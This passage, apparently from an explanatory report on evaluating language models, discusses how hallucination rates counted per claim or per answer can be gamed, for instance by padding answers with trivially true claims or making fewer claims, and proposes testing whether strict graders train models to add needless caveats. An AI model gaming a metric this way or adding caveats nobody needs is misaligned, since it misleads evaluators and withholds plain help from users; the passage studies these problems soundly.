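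Whether a hallucination rate counts claims or answers affects how a model can game it. Adding eight trivially true claims to the pupil's answer would halve its claim-level rate on the loose reading, from one in eight to one in sixteen. It would not change an answer-level rate, which a model can lower by making fewer claims. HalluHard limits the effect of length by checking at most five randomly chosen claims from each answer, though a model could still choose safer claims.

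Length can distort other tests too. OpenAI adjusts its scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. On the professional version, an answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. An answer-level hallucination rate would need the opposite adjustment, because longer answers have more chances to contain an error.

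None of these comparisons tests whether training with a strict grader would make a model add needless conditions to its answers. Valjakka and colleagues graded a fixed set of answers, and OpenAI compared finished models that differ in many ways besides their graders. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with a strict grader and one with a loose grader, and compare how often each adds needless conditions. Researchers could measure this, since OpenAI already checks Astra for excessive caveats when people ask harmless questions about sensitive subjects.
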